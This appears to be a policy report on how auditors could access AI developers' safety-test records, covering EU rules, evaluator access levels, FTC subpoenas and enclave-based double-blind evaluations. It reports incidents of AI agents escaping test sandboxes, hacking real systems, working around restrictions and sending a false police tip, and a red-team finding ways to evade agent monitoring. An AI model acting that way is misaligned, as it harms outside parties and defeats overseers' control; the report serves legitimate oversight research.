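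Vetted researchers could ask how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. They could also request results from tests of new features and records of how OpenAI moderates the service. For example, a psychologist could ask for the results of tests of how ChatGPT's search responds to people who mention suicide, since mental well-being is among the risks in the Act. Tests of whether the underlying model can help to make a pathogen are less certain to qualify, even though the Act also lists public security. The EU deals with such tests mainly through a separate code of practice for AI models. A researcher who applied in early January 2027 might wait until about the end of April for the coordinator's first decision.

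### Using the procedure for safety data

If lawmakers gave auditors of AI safety data a similar right, a regulator, not the developer, would decide whether to grant them access. The regulator would also set the end date, as coordinators do under the delegated act, so a developer could not end an audit at will the way Meta can end research in its library. If a developer said that 300 virology questions were too dangerous to share, it would have to support the claim, and the regulator could move the audit to a supervised room.

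A refusal would also come with reasons. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team could correct its documents, improve its security plan and apply again, whereas applicants to X sometimes received no details they could contest. Reasons would also show whether a regulator applied the same standard to all auditors, whether or not the developer liked them.

However, the procedure is too slow for a safety audit, because a contested request could still be unresolved when the model is replaced. The delegated act grants vetted status for one project at a time, so researchers have to prove their affiliation and security arrangements again for each new project. A regulator could instead approve a group of auditors in advance, then decide within days which records they needed for each new model. The regulator's staff would have to understand safety tests well enough to judge a developer's objections.

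## What outsiders can see of AI developers' safety data today

An EU regulator can order a social media platform to give vetted researchers its internal records. Outsiders have no comparable way to get an AI developer's safety test records, although ChatGPT's designation as a search engine may give them some access from 2027. Developers invite a few organisations to test their models, usually shortly before release, but mostly don't show them the company's own test questions, transcripts and scores.

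### Using the model and checking the records

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98 per cent of 5,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. An outside evaluator who can use the model might write 500 new requests and find that it refuses only 90 per cent. That would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show that the reported figure was wrong, because the new requests may be harder to refuse. An auditor with the developer's transcripts might find that graders had marked 200 harmful answers as refusals, which would lower the corrected figure to 94 per cent. But this auditor could not discover a weakness that none of the 5,000 requests had tested.

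Most outsiders can study an AI model only by using it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, reports that many independent organisations use public interfaces or get brief access to an unreleased model, rarely starting more than a few weeks before launch. Government institutes in the UK and the US have had deeper access, as have METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test advanced models. But developers decide what evaluators get, and evaluators rarely if ever receive training data or even basic documents about how a model was trained and deployed.

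Readers of a system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model, usually see less. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That is a large improvement if Anthropic graded the runs correctly, but outsiders would need the transcripts to check.

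### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three levels and distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. With *black-box* access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's internal calculations, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. *White-box* access gives full access to the internal calculations. Each level includes everything in the one before.

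| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including a version without safety training | Grey-box | White-box |
| The developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safety training data | Subjects covered | Subjects covered | The datasets, including prompts used in attacks |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

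Evaluators have often had less time than even the first level allows. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses using existing tests, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed runs.

Developers also gave outside evaluators little information. For one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance helps evaluators interpret their work, but they cannot verify it. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had described its training data beyond the first level, and no outside evaluation of a closed model with white-box access. They relied on public information, so some private arrangements may have been better.

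At least one outside review has since examined a developer's internal systems in more depth. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes how two researchers, one of them from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor AI agents inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a form of training by trial and error, when the review began, which nobody could have discovered by sending prompts to a released model. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to these runs for its most capable models.

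The three levels combine types of access that an auditor may want separately. For example, someone regrading 5,000 transcripts needs the information in level 3 but doesn't need to see the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues allow for this by letting a developer choose a different level for each type of access.

### How risky is sharing test data?

Developers often cite security as a reason for limiting access. A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, tried to work out which kinds of access are dangerous. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports on three workshops and interviews that involved 39 experts, including staff of AI developers. Google supported the project.

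The taskforce rated each type of access by what an attacker could do with it. It rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, and evaluation data and results as among the least dangerous overall, along with ordinary prompting. However, it rated the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation data as high, because attackers can use leaked findings to learn where a model is weak.

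These ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They cover evaluation data as a whole, although a table of scores is much safer to share than a transcript that explains how to make a pathogen. Still, the ratings weaken the case for withholding all of a developer's test records on security grounds from outsiders who are allowed to use the model.

Hurel and colleagues propose that developers, evaluators and policymakers agree on common terms for levels of access, adopt shared standards for granting and ending access, and collect evidence from real incidents to revise the ratings. They suggest safeguards such as vetting evaluators, logging their sessions and closing their accounts automatically when the work ends. The proposals are voluntary, and the taskforce did not consider access for regulators.

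### What the EU code of practice promises evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

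The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers' outside testing with the code. Four of them (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) are not on the Commission's list of signatories. The Act still applies to any of their advanced models on the EU market, but these developers have to show compliance another way.

Under the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories promise to give external evaluators adequate:

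- access to the model, including its internals and the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate
- information, including "relevant training data, test sets, and past model evaluation results" where appropriate
- time, with at least 20 business days suitable for most evaluations
- computing power and technical support.

The promise of information comes closest to a right to see safety data, but "where appropriate" gives developers a lot of discretion. A developer could argue that evaluators who bring their own tests don't need its old transcripts. Charnock and colleagues, who matched their three levels to the code's wording, put full transcripts in level 3, beyond what they consider the current state of the art. On that reading, a developer could comply without sharing the full transcripts of any test. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

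External evaluators can be organisations or individuals. They need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect trade secrets. They must also be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. The code does not define how large a fee would create financial dependence, which matters because the field is small and developers may be an evaluator's main customers.

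Signatories can do without external evaluators if they search early and find nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough. They can also skip external evaluation if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on simple tests of relevant capabilities, so whether an outsider tests the model depends partly on the developer's own scores. If those scores are wrong, there may be no external evaluator to notice, although the developer must justify the exemption to the EU's AI Office.

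The Commission's AI Office also gets a report on each model with all the relevant test results, a description of the scoring and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples can show what a test looks like but are a weak check on its scores. If graders had got 10 per cent of the transcripts wrong, there would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that all five samples had been graded correctly. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. It can ask for more samples, but the code doesn't give external evaluators the right to do so.

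### Who enforces the code

If a developer refuses evaluators access, they cannot ask a regulator to grant it, unlike vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act. They can complain to the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act. Anyone may report a suspected breach, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to make changes. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate models. These experts would have legal backing that invited evaluators lack. The AI Office may need their help, because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU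 AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests about security, external evaluation and model monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, links these requests to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations.

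The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were not enough. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

### What became of the safe-harbour proposal

Researchers who test a model's safeguards without an invitation often have to try to get harmful answers, which can break the developer's terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts.

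The EU code contains a similar promise for models already on the market. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. Developers can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

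This covers less than Longpre and colleagues wanted, because the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators and only signatories make the promise. In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues still listed a safe harbour as something for developers and evaluators to write into their contracts. Even a universal safe harbour would only protect people who test models, and would not give them the developer's records.

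### When a developer searches its own records

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 records, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a far larger search. It also reports that one model had uploaded a malicious software package and another had attacked a real company's website in four runs.

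In a follow-up, Anthropic published the transcript of one incident for others to analyse. The company had also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and found that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Outsiders can now check Anthropic's reading of this incident, but one transcript doesn't show how typical it was.

On 9 October Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

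In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the case "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times covered it.

Anthropic disclosed these incidents even though they were embarrassing, which makes its account more believable. But the public depended on the company to design the search, judge the results and decide what to release. A developer that searched less carefully would have found fewer incidents and might have looked safer.

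An auditor with access to the same records could estimate how many incidents the developer's search missed. Suppose the developer finds 40 incidents, and an auditor's separate search finds 30, including 20 that are also on the developer's list. The developer has caught two thirds of the auditor's incidents. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the total would be about 60, including about ten that neither search found. The true number could be higher, because an incident that is hard for one search to find is often hard for the other too. This method doesn't need a complete list of incidents, but the auditor needs to be able to search all the records, not just the incidents the developer picked out.

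### What US regulators can demand

In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that had begun that summer. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

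An academic who wanted the same documents could only ask for them. A company that ignores such a request risks some criticism at most, not the court order that could follow if it ignored a subpoena.

The FTC's demands are still a poor substitute for an outside audit. The agency is investigating whether companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. Even if it found that a developer had hidden an incident, it might never ask whether a biology test measured the right skills. Documents that the agency obtains by subpoena are also generally confidential under US law, so researchers may never see them.

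State law gives auditors little help. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state office. The Act does not entitle outside evaluators to the underlying records. A stricter California bill would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

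### Both sides have something to hide

Evaluators also need to protect information, mainly to keep their test questions out of later models' training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that most proposals for outside access protect the developer's information but neglect the evaluator's.

They define the problem with sets of information. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private from the evaluator, and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things the other way round. A *mutual privacy problem* exists when

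P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

which means that each side needs something the other wants to keep private. For example, an evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer is reluctant to share because it could help a criminal. The developer may then want to watch how the evaluator uses it, which would reveal the evaluator's test questions.

Evaluators may also want to hide their methods from developers. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an official emissions test from details such as steering wheel position and then changed how their engines ran. An AI developer would hardly need to detect a test this way, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld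 their fully private set, because the questions would have to pass through OpenAI's servers.

Existing guidance differs on how closely developers may monitor outside evaluations. Signatories to the EU code may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluation without the evaluator's permission. Hurel and colleagues, however, recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing patterns in their queries, partly to stop anyone from copying a model by querying it systematically. A developer that did this would almost certainly learn something about the tests.

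Some people think developers should see what evaluators are doing, because developers know their models best and can help. After an early evaluation by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have made the work more effective if it had known more about the methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that secrecy has this drawback. They suggest giving evaluators more information about the model instead, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knows. Because secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge an evaluation's quality, they suggest accrediting evaluators or publishing more about tests on less sensitive subjects.

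A trusted intermediary could see both sides' information and pass on only what each needs. For instance, it could confirm that an evaluator had stayed within the agreed limits without showing the developer any questions. This arrangement requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and they have little reason to do so while evaluations remain voluntary. Bucknall and colleagues also see promise in cryptography and hardware enclaves, which could let software do part of the intermediary's job.

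## Two trials of auditing without handing over data

An outsider can analyse a closed dataset without getting a copy or reading any records. The outsider writes a program, and the owner runs it on the data and returns only the results. OpenMined, a nonprofit that has developed software for this since 2017, tried the method on an AI training dataset with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab. In 2026 OpenMined helped with a more ambitious trial, in which two outside organisations tested a Google DeepMind model using questions that Google was not supposed to be able to read.

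### Searching a training dataset unseen

For the trial, EleutherAI hosted a private dataset of more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text. The UK's AI Safety Institute supplied a second non-public dataset with a lot of sensitive information about three biological agents: *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium; the influenza virus; and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is harmless to most adults. They stood in for more dangerous pathogens because the partners wanted to test the method rather than find a real hazard.

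The evaluator's task was to find out whether the dataset contained material on the three agents. In a real audit, the same kind of search could test a developer's claim that it had removed weapons-related biology from its training data. The partners used PySyft, OpenMined's free software library, and worked in five steps:

1. EleutherAI gave the evaluator mock data, which had the same structure as the real documents but invented contents.
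2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the program and could approve it or ask for changes.
4. The approved program ran on the real data, which stayed with EleutherAI.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary to the evaluator, without the documents.

The program ranked documents with TF-IDF, a standard formula that gives a document a high score if it uses the search term often and few other documents use it. A page that mentions "subtilis" ten times scores highly, while a common word such as "people" adds very little to a page's score.

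EleutherAI reported *precision*, the share of flagged documents that were relevant, and *recall*, the share of relevant documents that the search flagged. The last three columns of the table are estimates calculated from the published percentages and a total of 200,000 documents.

| Search term | Documents flagged | Precision | Recall | Number flagged | Relevant and flagged | Relevant in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
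| "subtilis" | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| "RSV" | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 | 60 | 7 | 11 |
| "influenza" | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 60 | 13 | 22 |

For "RSV", 0.03 per cent of 200,000 documents is about 60. With a precision of 0.11, about 7 of those were relevant. These 7 made up 60 per cent of all the relevant documents, so the dataset held about 11. The search missed about 4 of them and raised more than 50 false alarms. EleutherAI thinks "subtilis" worked better because people write the name in fewer ways. (It also says that the evaluation flagged roughly 60 documents. The table adds up to about 140, so either the searches overlapped heavily or the figure of 60 covers only one of them.)

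EleutherAI argues that such errors matter little because the aim was a yes-or-no answer. That is true if the answer is yes and somebody confirms it by reading the documents. But the evaluator could not read them, and a count of 60 hits for "RSV" would have been badly misleading on its own. If a search finds nothing, the main worry is low recall, because a search that misses four in ten relevant documents could easily miss the only one in a dataset.

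A real audit would also lack these accuracy figures, which EleutherAI could calculate only because it knew which documents were relevant. It concluded that evaluators should measure how well a program works on their own data before running it remotely, and suggested that owners could release a small sample of documents for evaluators to read.

### Trusting the owner to run the program

The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI. A less honest owner could delete the worst documents before running the program or make up the summary afterwards. EleutherAI inspected the results before the evaluator saw them, which lets an owner catch a leak but also lets it withhold an embarrassing finding. EleutherAI acknowledges that evaluators need much better assurance that the program ran as agreed and on the promised data.

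OpenMined's software had the same weakness when researchers used it to study social media. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the French video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers query data in 2023 on how strongly its algorithm recommended each video. The researchers tested their code on mock data, and Dailymotion then approved it and ran it on the real records. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. This finding favored Dailymotion, and outsiders had no independent way to check the data behind it.

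The arrangement spared both sides a long legal review because the researchers never saw the data. A historian studying a conflict could use a similar query to find out how many of the pages Facebook removed in Myanmar had shared an administrator, without learning anyone's name. But Facebook would have to agree to answer. Beers and Toner point out that data owners could refuse any question in all of OpenMined's deployments up to then, and they suggest legislation to make companies accept important research that they would rather decline.

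The owner reviews the program and so also learns what the evaluator is looking for, much as it could by monitoring an audit in its own clean room. OpenMined's later trials used special hardware to reduce this problem and the need to trust whoever runs the program.

### How a hardware enclave works

Anyone who rents a computer in a data centre normally has to trust its operator, who could read the data in memory, or run a different program and send back false results. A *hardware enclave* is a part of a processor that guards against both. It keeps data encrypted in memory so that the operator cannot read it, and it lets outsiders check which software it is running.

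*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how this protection works. In the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt the memory, and it destroys this key when the enclave stops. An operator who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

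Encryption doesn't help if the software inside the enclave sends the data out again. Before handing over anything, a user therefore has to know exactly what that software is. This takes three mechanisms:

- **Measurement.** As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware to the application, before running it. The chip signs the list of hashes, and this signed statement is an *attestation*.
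- **Reproducible builds.** The hashes mean little unless outsiders know which program produced them. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can compile it, compute the hash and see whether it matches the attestation. One honest person who gets a different result can expose a substituted program.
- **Verification.** Each user checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. The user also sends the enclave a random number that the attestation must include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. The attestation contains an encryption key as well, which ties the user's connection to that particular enclave.

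Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The lowest layers of software are closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild them, and every signature depends on the manufacturer's keys. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud operator and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the system. That assumes the hardware has no flaws, but *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. The attestation shows which version of the firmware a machine is running, so users can at least refuse a version with a known weakness.

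An enclave can also serve two parties who distrust each other. For example, two millionaires may want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs who has more, and deletes everything. Each checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running this program, and only then sends in their balance.

### Testing a Google model with hidden questions

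In an AI evaluation, the model and the test questions take the place of the two bank balances. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that on 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it described as the first "double-blind" evaluations of a company's own frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from an earlier generation. Google wanted to keep the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, and the evaluators wanted to keep their questions private.

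Bucknall and colleagues describe this mutual privacy problem. Evaluators usually rely on the developer's promise not to store their questions, and even an honest developer might break that promise by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, carried out the first evaluation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute carried out the second, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI used reserve questions that no model had ever processed from AILuminate, a safety test made by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.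 AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and graded them itself. The Singapore institute used its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

The millionaires could agree on a program because neither minded the other reading it, but AI developers and evaluators often have trade secrets in their code. OpenMined's solution lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. Each side can then be fairly confident that the other's hidden code will not send data anywhere, without knowing what that code calculates.

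Trask and colleagues set out the whole procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the questions and the code for the test. Both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them starts an enclave at a cloud provider and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation of its software.
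4. If their code has to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model or the questions. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
5. Each side uploads its private material and its code, with any secret parts blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, along with an attestation that the hidden parts use only approved functions, and then approves it.
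7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

The evaluation ran on Google Cloud, using an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100, a graphics chip that supports enclaves. Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed at less than 5 per cent, but this figure comes from Nvidia's engineers, not the trial. They published no safety scores for Gemini, so the trial provides evidence about the method but little about the model.

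### From a rehearsal to real secrets

OpenMined had rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). The rehearsal used only public material. GPT-2, a model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows from a biology dataset for the institute's questions.

| | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 evaluations |
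|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Evaluator | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI, then Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, secret weights |
| Questions | Five rows, public | Unreleased questions |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google |
| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |

The rehearsal took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call together. Transferring the files, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. These times exclude any legal work before the call. The test put only five questions to a tiny model, so it doesn't show how much computing time a serious test would need. The participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted a simple sign that a result was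 sound, like the padlock in a web browser.

The 2026 evaluations had the same bottleneck. Trask and colleagues write that legal agreements and code review now delay such work more than the hardware does, though they give no hours or costs. The delay was probably unavoidable the first time, when Google's lawyers and security staff had to assess a system nobody had used before. Whether later evaluations go faster depends on how much of the paperwork and approved code the parties can reuse.

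### How blind was Google?

Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report describes three weaknesses in that guarantee.

AVERI could not inspect all the Google code that handled its questions. The plan was to run Gemini using only functions from open-source libraries, so that the approved list could cover everything, but rewriting Google's own functions this way turned out to be too much work for the project. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

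AVERI also could not fully check the operating system. Google publishes its source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes a private signing key, so someone who compiles the same source code gets a file with a different hash.

Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and Google was the company that the evaluators were hiding their questions from. This weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that a cloud provider has little reason to conspire with a chip manufacturer against its own customer. The 2024 rehearsal was better in this respect, because Anthropic's partners relied on Microsoft and Nvidia.

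None of this suggests that Google looked at the questions. The enclave still protects well against accidents, such as an ordinary server log ending up in a training dataset, and accidental contamination was one of the main problems the trial was meant to solve. It protects less well against a developer that wants to cheat, because the developer could hide something in the code that nobody else can inspect. An evaluator could improve this fairly easily by using another company's cloud and having an independent body verify the attestation, but replacing the secret code would take more work.

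The technical report describes no check that the weights in the enclave were those behind the service Google's customers use. This matters because developers often have many versions of a model. Trask and colleagues cite one leading developer that tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer.

Schnabl and colleagues propose a way to check that the model a developer serves to the public is the one that was tested. Their enclave publishes an attestation that links a hash of the model to its test result. The developer then runs the public service in enclaves too, and each answer comes with an attestation that the same model produced it. If the developer swapped the model, the hash would change. This would require running the whole service in enclaves, which is a much bigger commitment than lending out a model for one test.

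### What has followed

The US government has taken an interest in the same software. In March 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that its AI centre, then known as CAISI, would work with OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems when the data, model or test has to stay secret. The research will inform voluntary standards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The agreement came five months before Google's announcement. It does not give the centre power to make developers take part.

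No results from this agreement seem to have appeared by early December 2026, which is not surprising given how long a similar one took. The centre, now called CAISSI, announced a partnership with the company Scale AI in February 2025, and their first test came out 20 months later (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The test, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale used it on about 30 models, and one of its executives told FedScoop it was key that the models had never seen the questions before. A test like this would benefit from double-blind evaluation, since the questions could leak from any developer that receives them.

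The main technical challenge is handling larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics chip, but the biggest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections between them. The organisers of the 2024 rehearsal warned that clusters create new ways for secrets to leak, such as through the timing of messages between chips. Other researchers are working on alternatives. At a May meeting described in FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to check AI systems without full access, using enclaves, mathematical proofs that a computation was correct, and physical sensors.

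### Reversing the roles for a safety dataset

The double-blind evaluations produced new answers to the evaluators' own questions but gave AVERI no access to Google's existing safety tests. In an audit of a developer's safety dataset, the secret questions belong to the developer, who also has the model's answers and the scores. The auditor supplies a program to check them.

EleutherAI's trial assigned the roles this way but used no enclave, so the two methods would have to be combined. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave harmful answers in 50 of 5,000 test transcripts. The developer uploads the transcripts to an enclave, and the auditor uploads a program that regrades them. The program might include a list of the kinds of harmful answers that graders tend to miss, such as those that start with a refusal and then give harmful instructions. Keeping the list secret would stop the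 developer from correcting only those transcripts before the audit.

The developer would worry that a hidden program might leak the transcripts. Banning network connections would not be enough, because the result can carry a message. A program could report a failure rate to 200 decimal places and encode a paragraph from a transcript in the digits. The developer could prevent this by restricting the form of the result. A single whole number from 0 to 5,000 can carry no more information than about two letters of text. A full table of results could carry much more, so somebody would have to run an output check.

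Regrading would probably require an AI model inside the enclave, which used to be impractical. Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on ordinary processors, with a small open model compressed to fit. It processed 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model, uncompressed and on a graphics chip without an enclave, processed 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. If each of the 5,000 transcripts were 20,000 tokens long, processing them all would take about 20 months and $5,800 on the prototype, or about six days and $120 on the graphics chip. An enclave on a graphics chip, like the one in the Gemini trial, should come much closer to six days and $120, though a larger and more reliable grading model would cost more.

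Experts still have to read the questions and any disputed answers, which they cannot do inside an enclave. An auditor could use the enclave to pick out 100 doubtful transcripts and then read only those in a clean room.

### What attestation could prove

In Schnabl and colleagues' system, an attestation links the inputs of a test to its result. For the audit of an existing dataset, a simplified version would be

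A = sign(h(C), h(D), R)

where C is the auditor's program, D is the developer's file, h is the hash function, R is the result and "sign" stands for the chip's signature. If the regrading program found 94 harmful answers, where the developer had reported 50, the attestation would prove that this program ran on this file and returned 94. The developer could not blame a bug that the auditor had added later, and the auditor could not invent the number. Anyone with the attestation could check the signature and the two hashes, without seeing a single transcript. This would fill the gap that EleutherAI's evaluator faced, at least for the program and the result.

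The attestation would not prove that the developer had supplied the right file. The developer might have calculated its published figure from one set of transcripts and given the auditor a cleaner set, in which a second round of grading had already fixed the mistakes. The enclave would process this file correctly and sign the result. As a simple precaution, the developer could publish the hash of its file on the same day as its safety report. If that hash matched the one in the attestation, the auditor could recompute the published figure from the same file.

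Even a matching hash would not show that the file was complete. If the developer ran 6,000 tests, deleted the 1,000 worst and then computed the hash of the remaining 5,000, the file would still match in every later check. The hash also would not rule out edits made before it was computed, and the same limit applies to archived war footage.

Running the original tests inside an enclave would make edits to the transcripts detectable. Schnabl and colleagues' system can sign each answer together with hashes of the model and the question, so a developer could not alter an answer afterwards without invalidating the signature. The developer could still leave some signed answers out of the file, and only a log of every run would reveal the omission.

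## What the cases share, and a design for auditing a safety dataset

In most arrangements for studying closed data, the party under scrutiny also chooses the data. The table compares nine of them.

| | Who selects the data | Who admits researchers | Where analysis happens | Who checks outputs | Can outsiders test completeness? | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook URLs dataset | Facebook | Academic partners and Facebook | Facebook's servers | Facebook, for privacy | Partly, against other published figures | Facebook |
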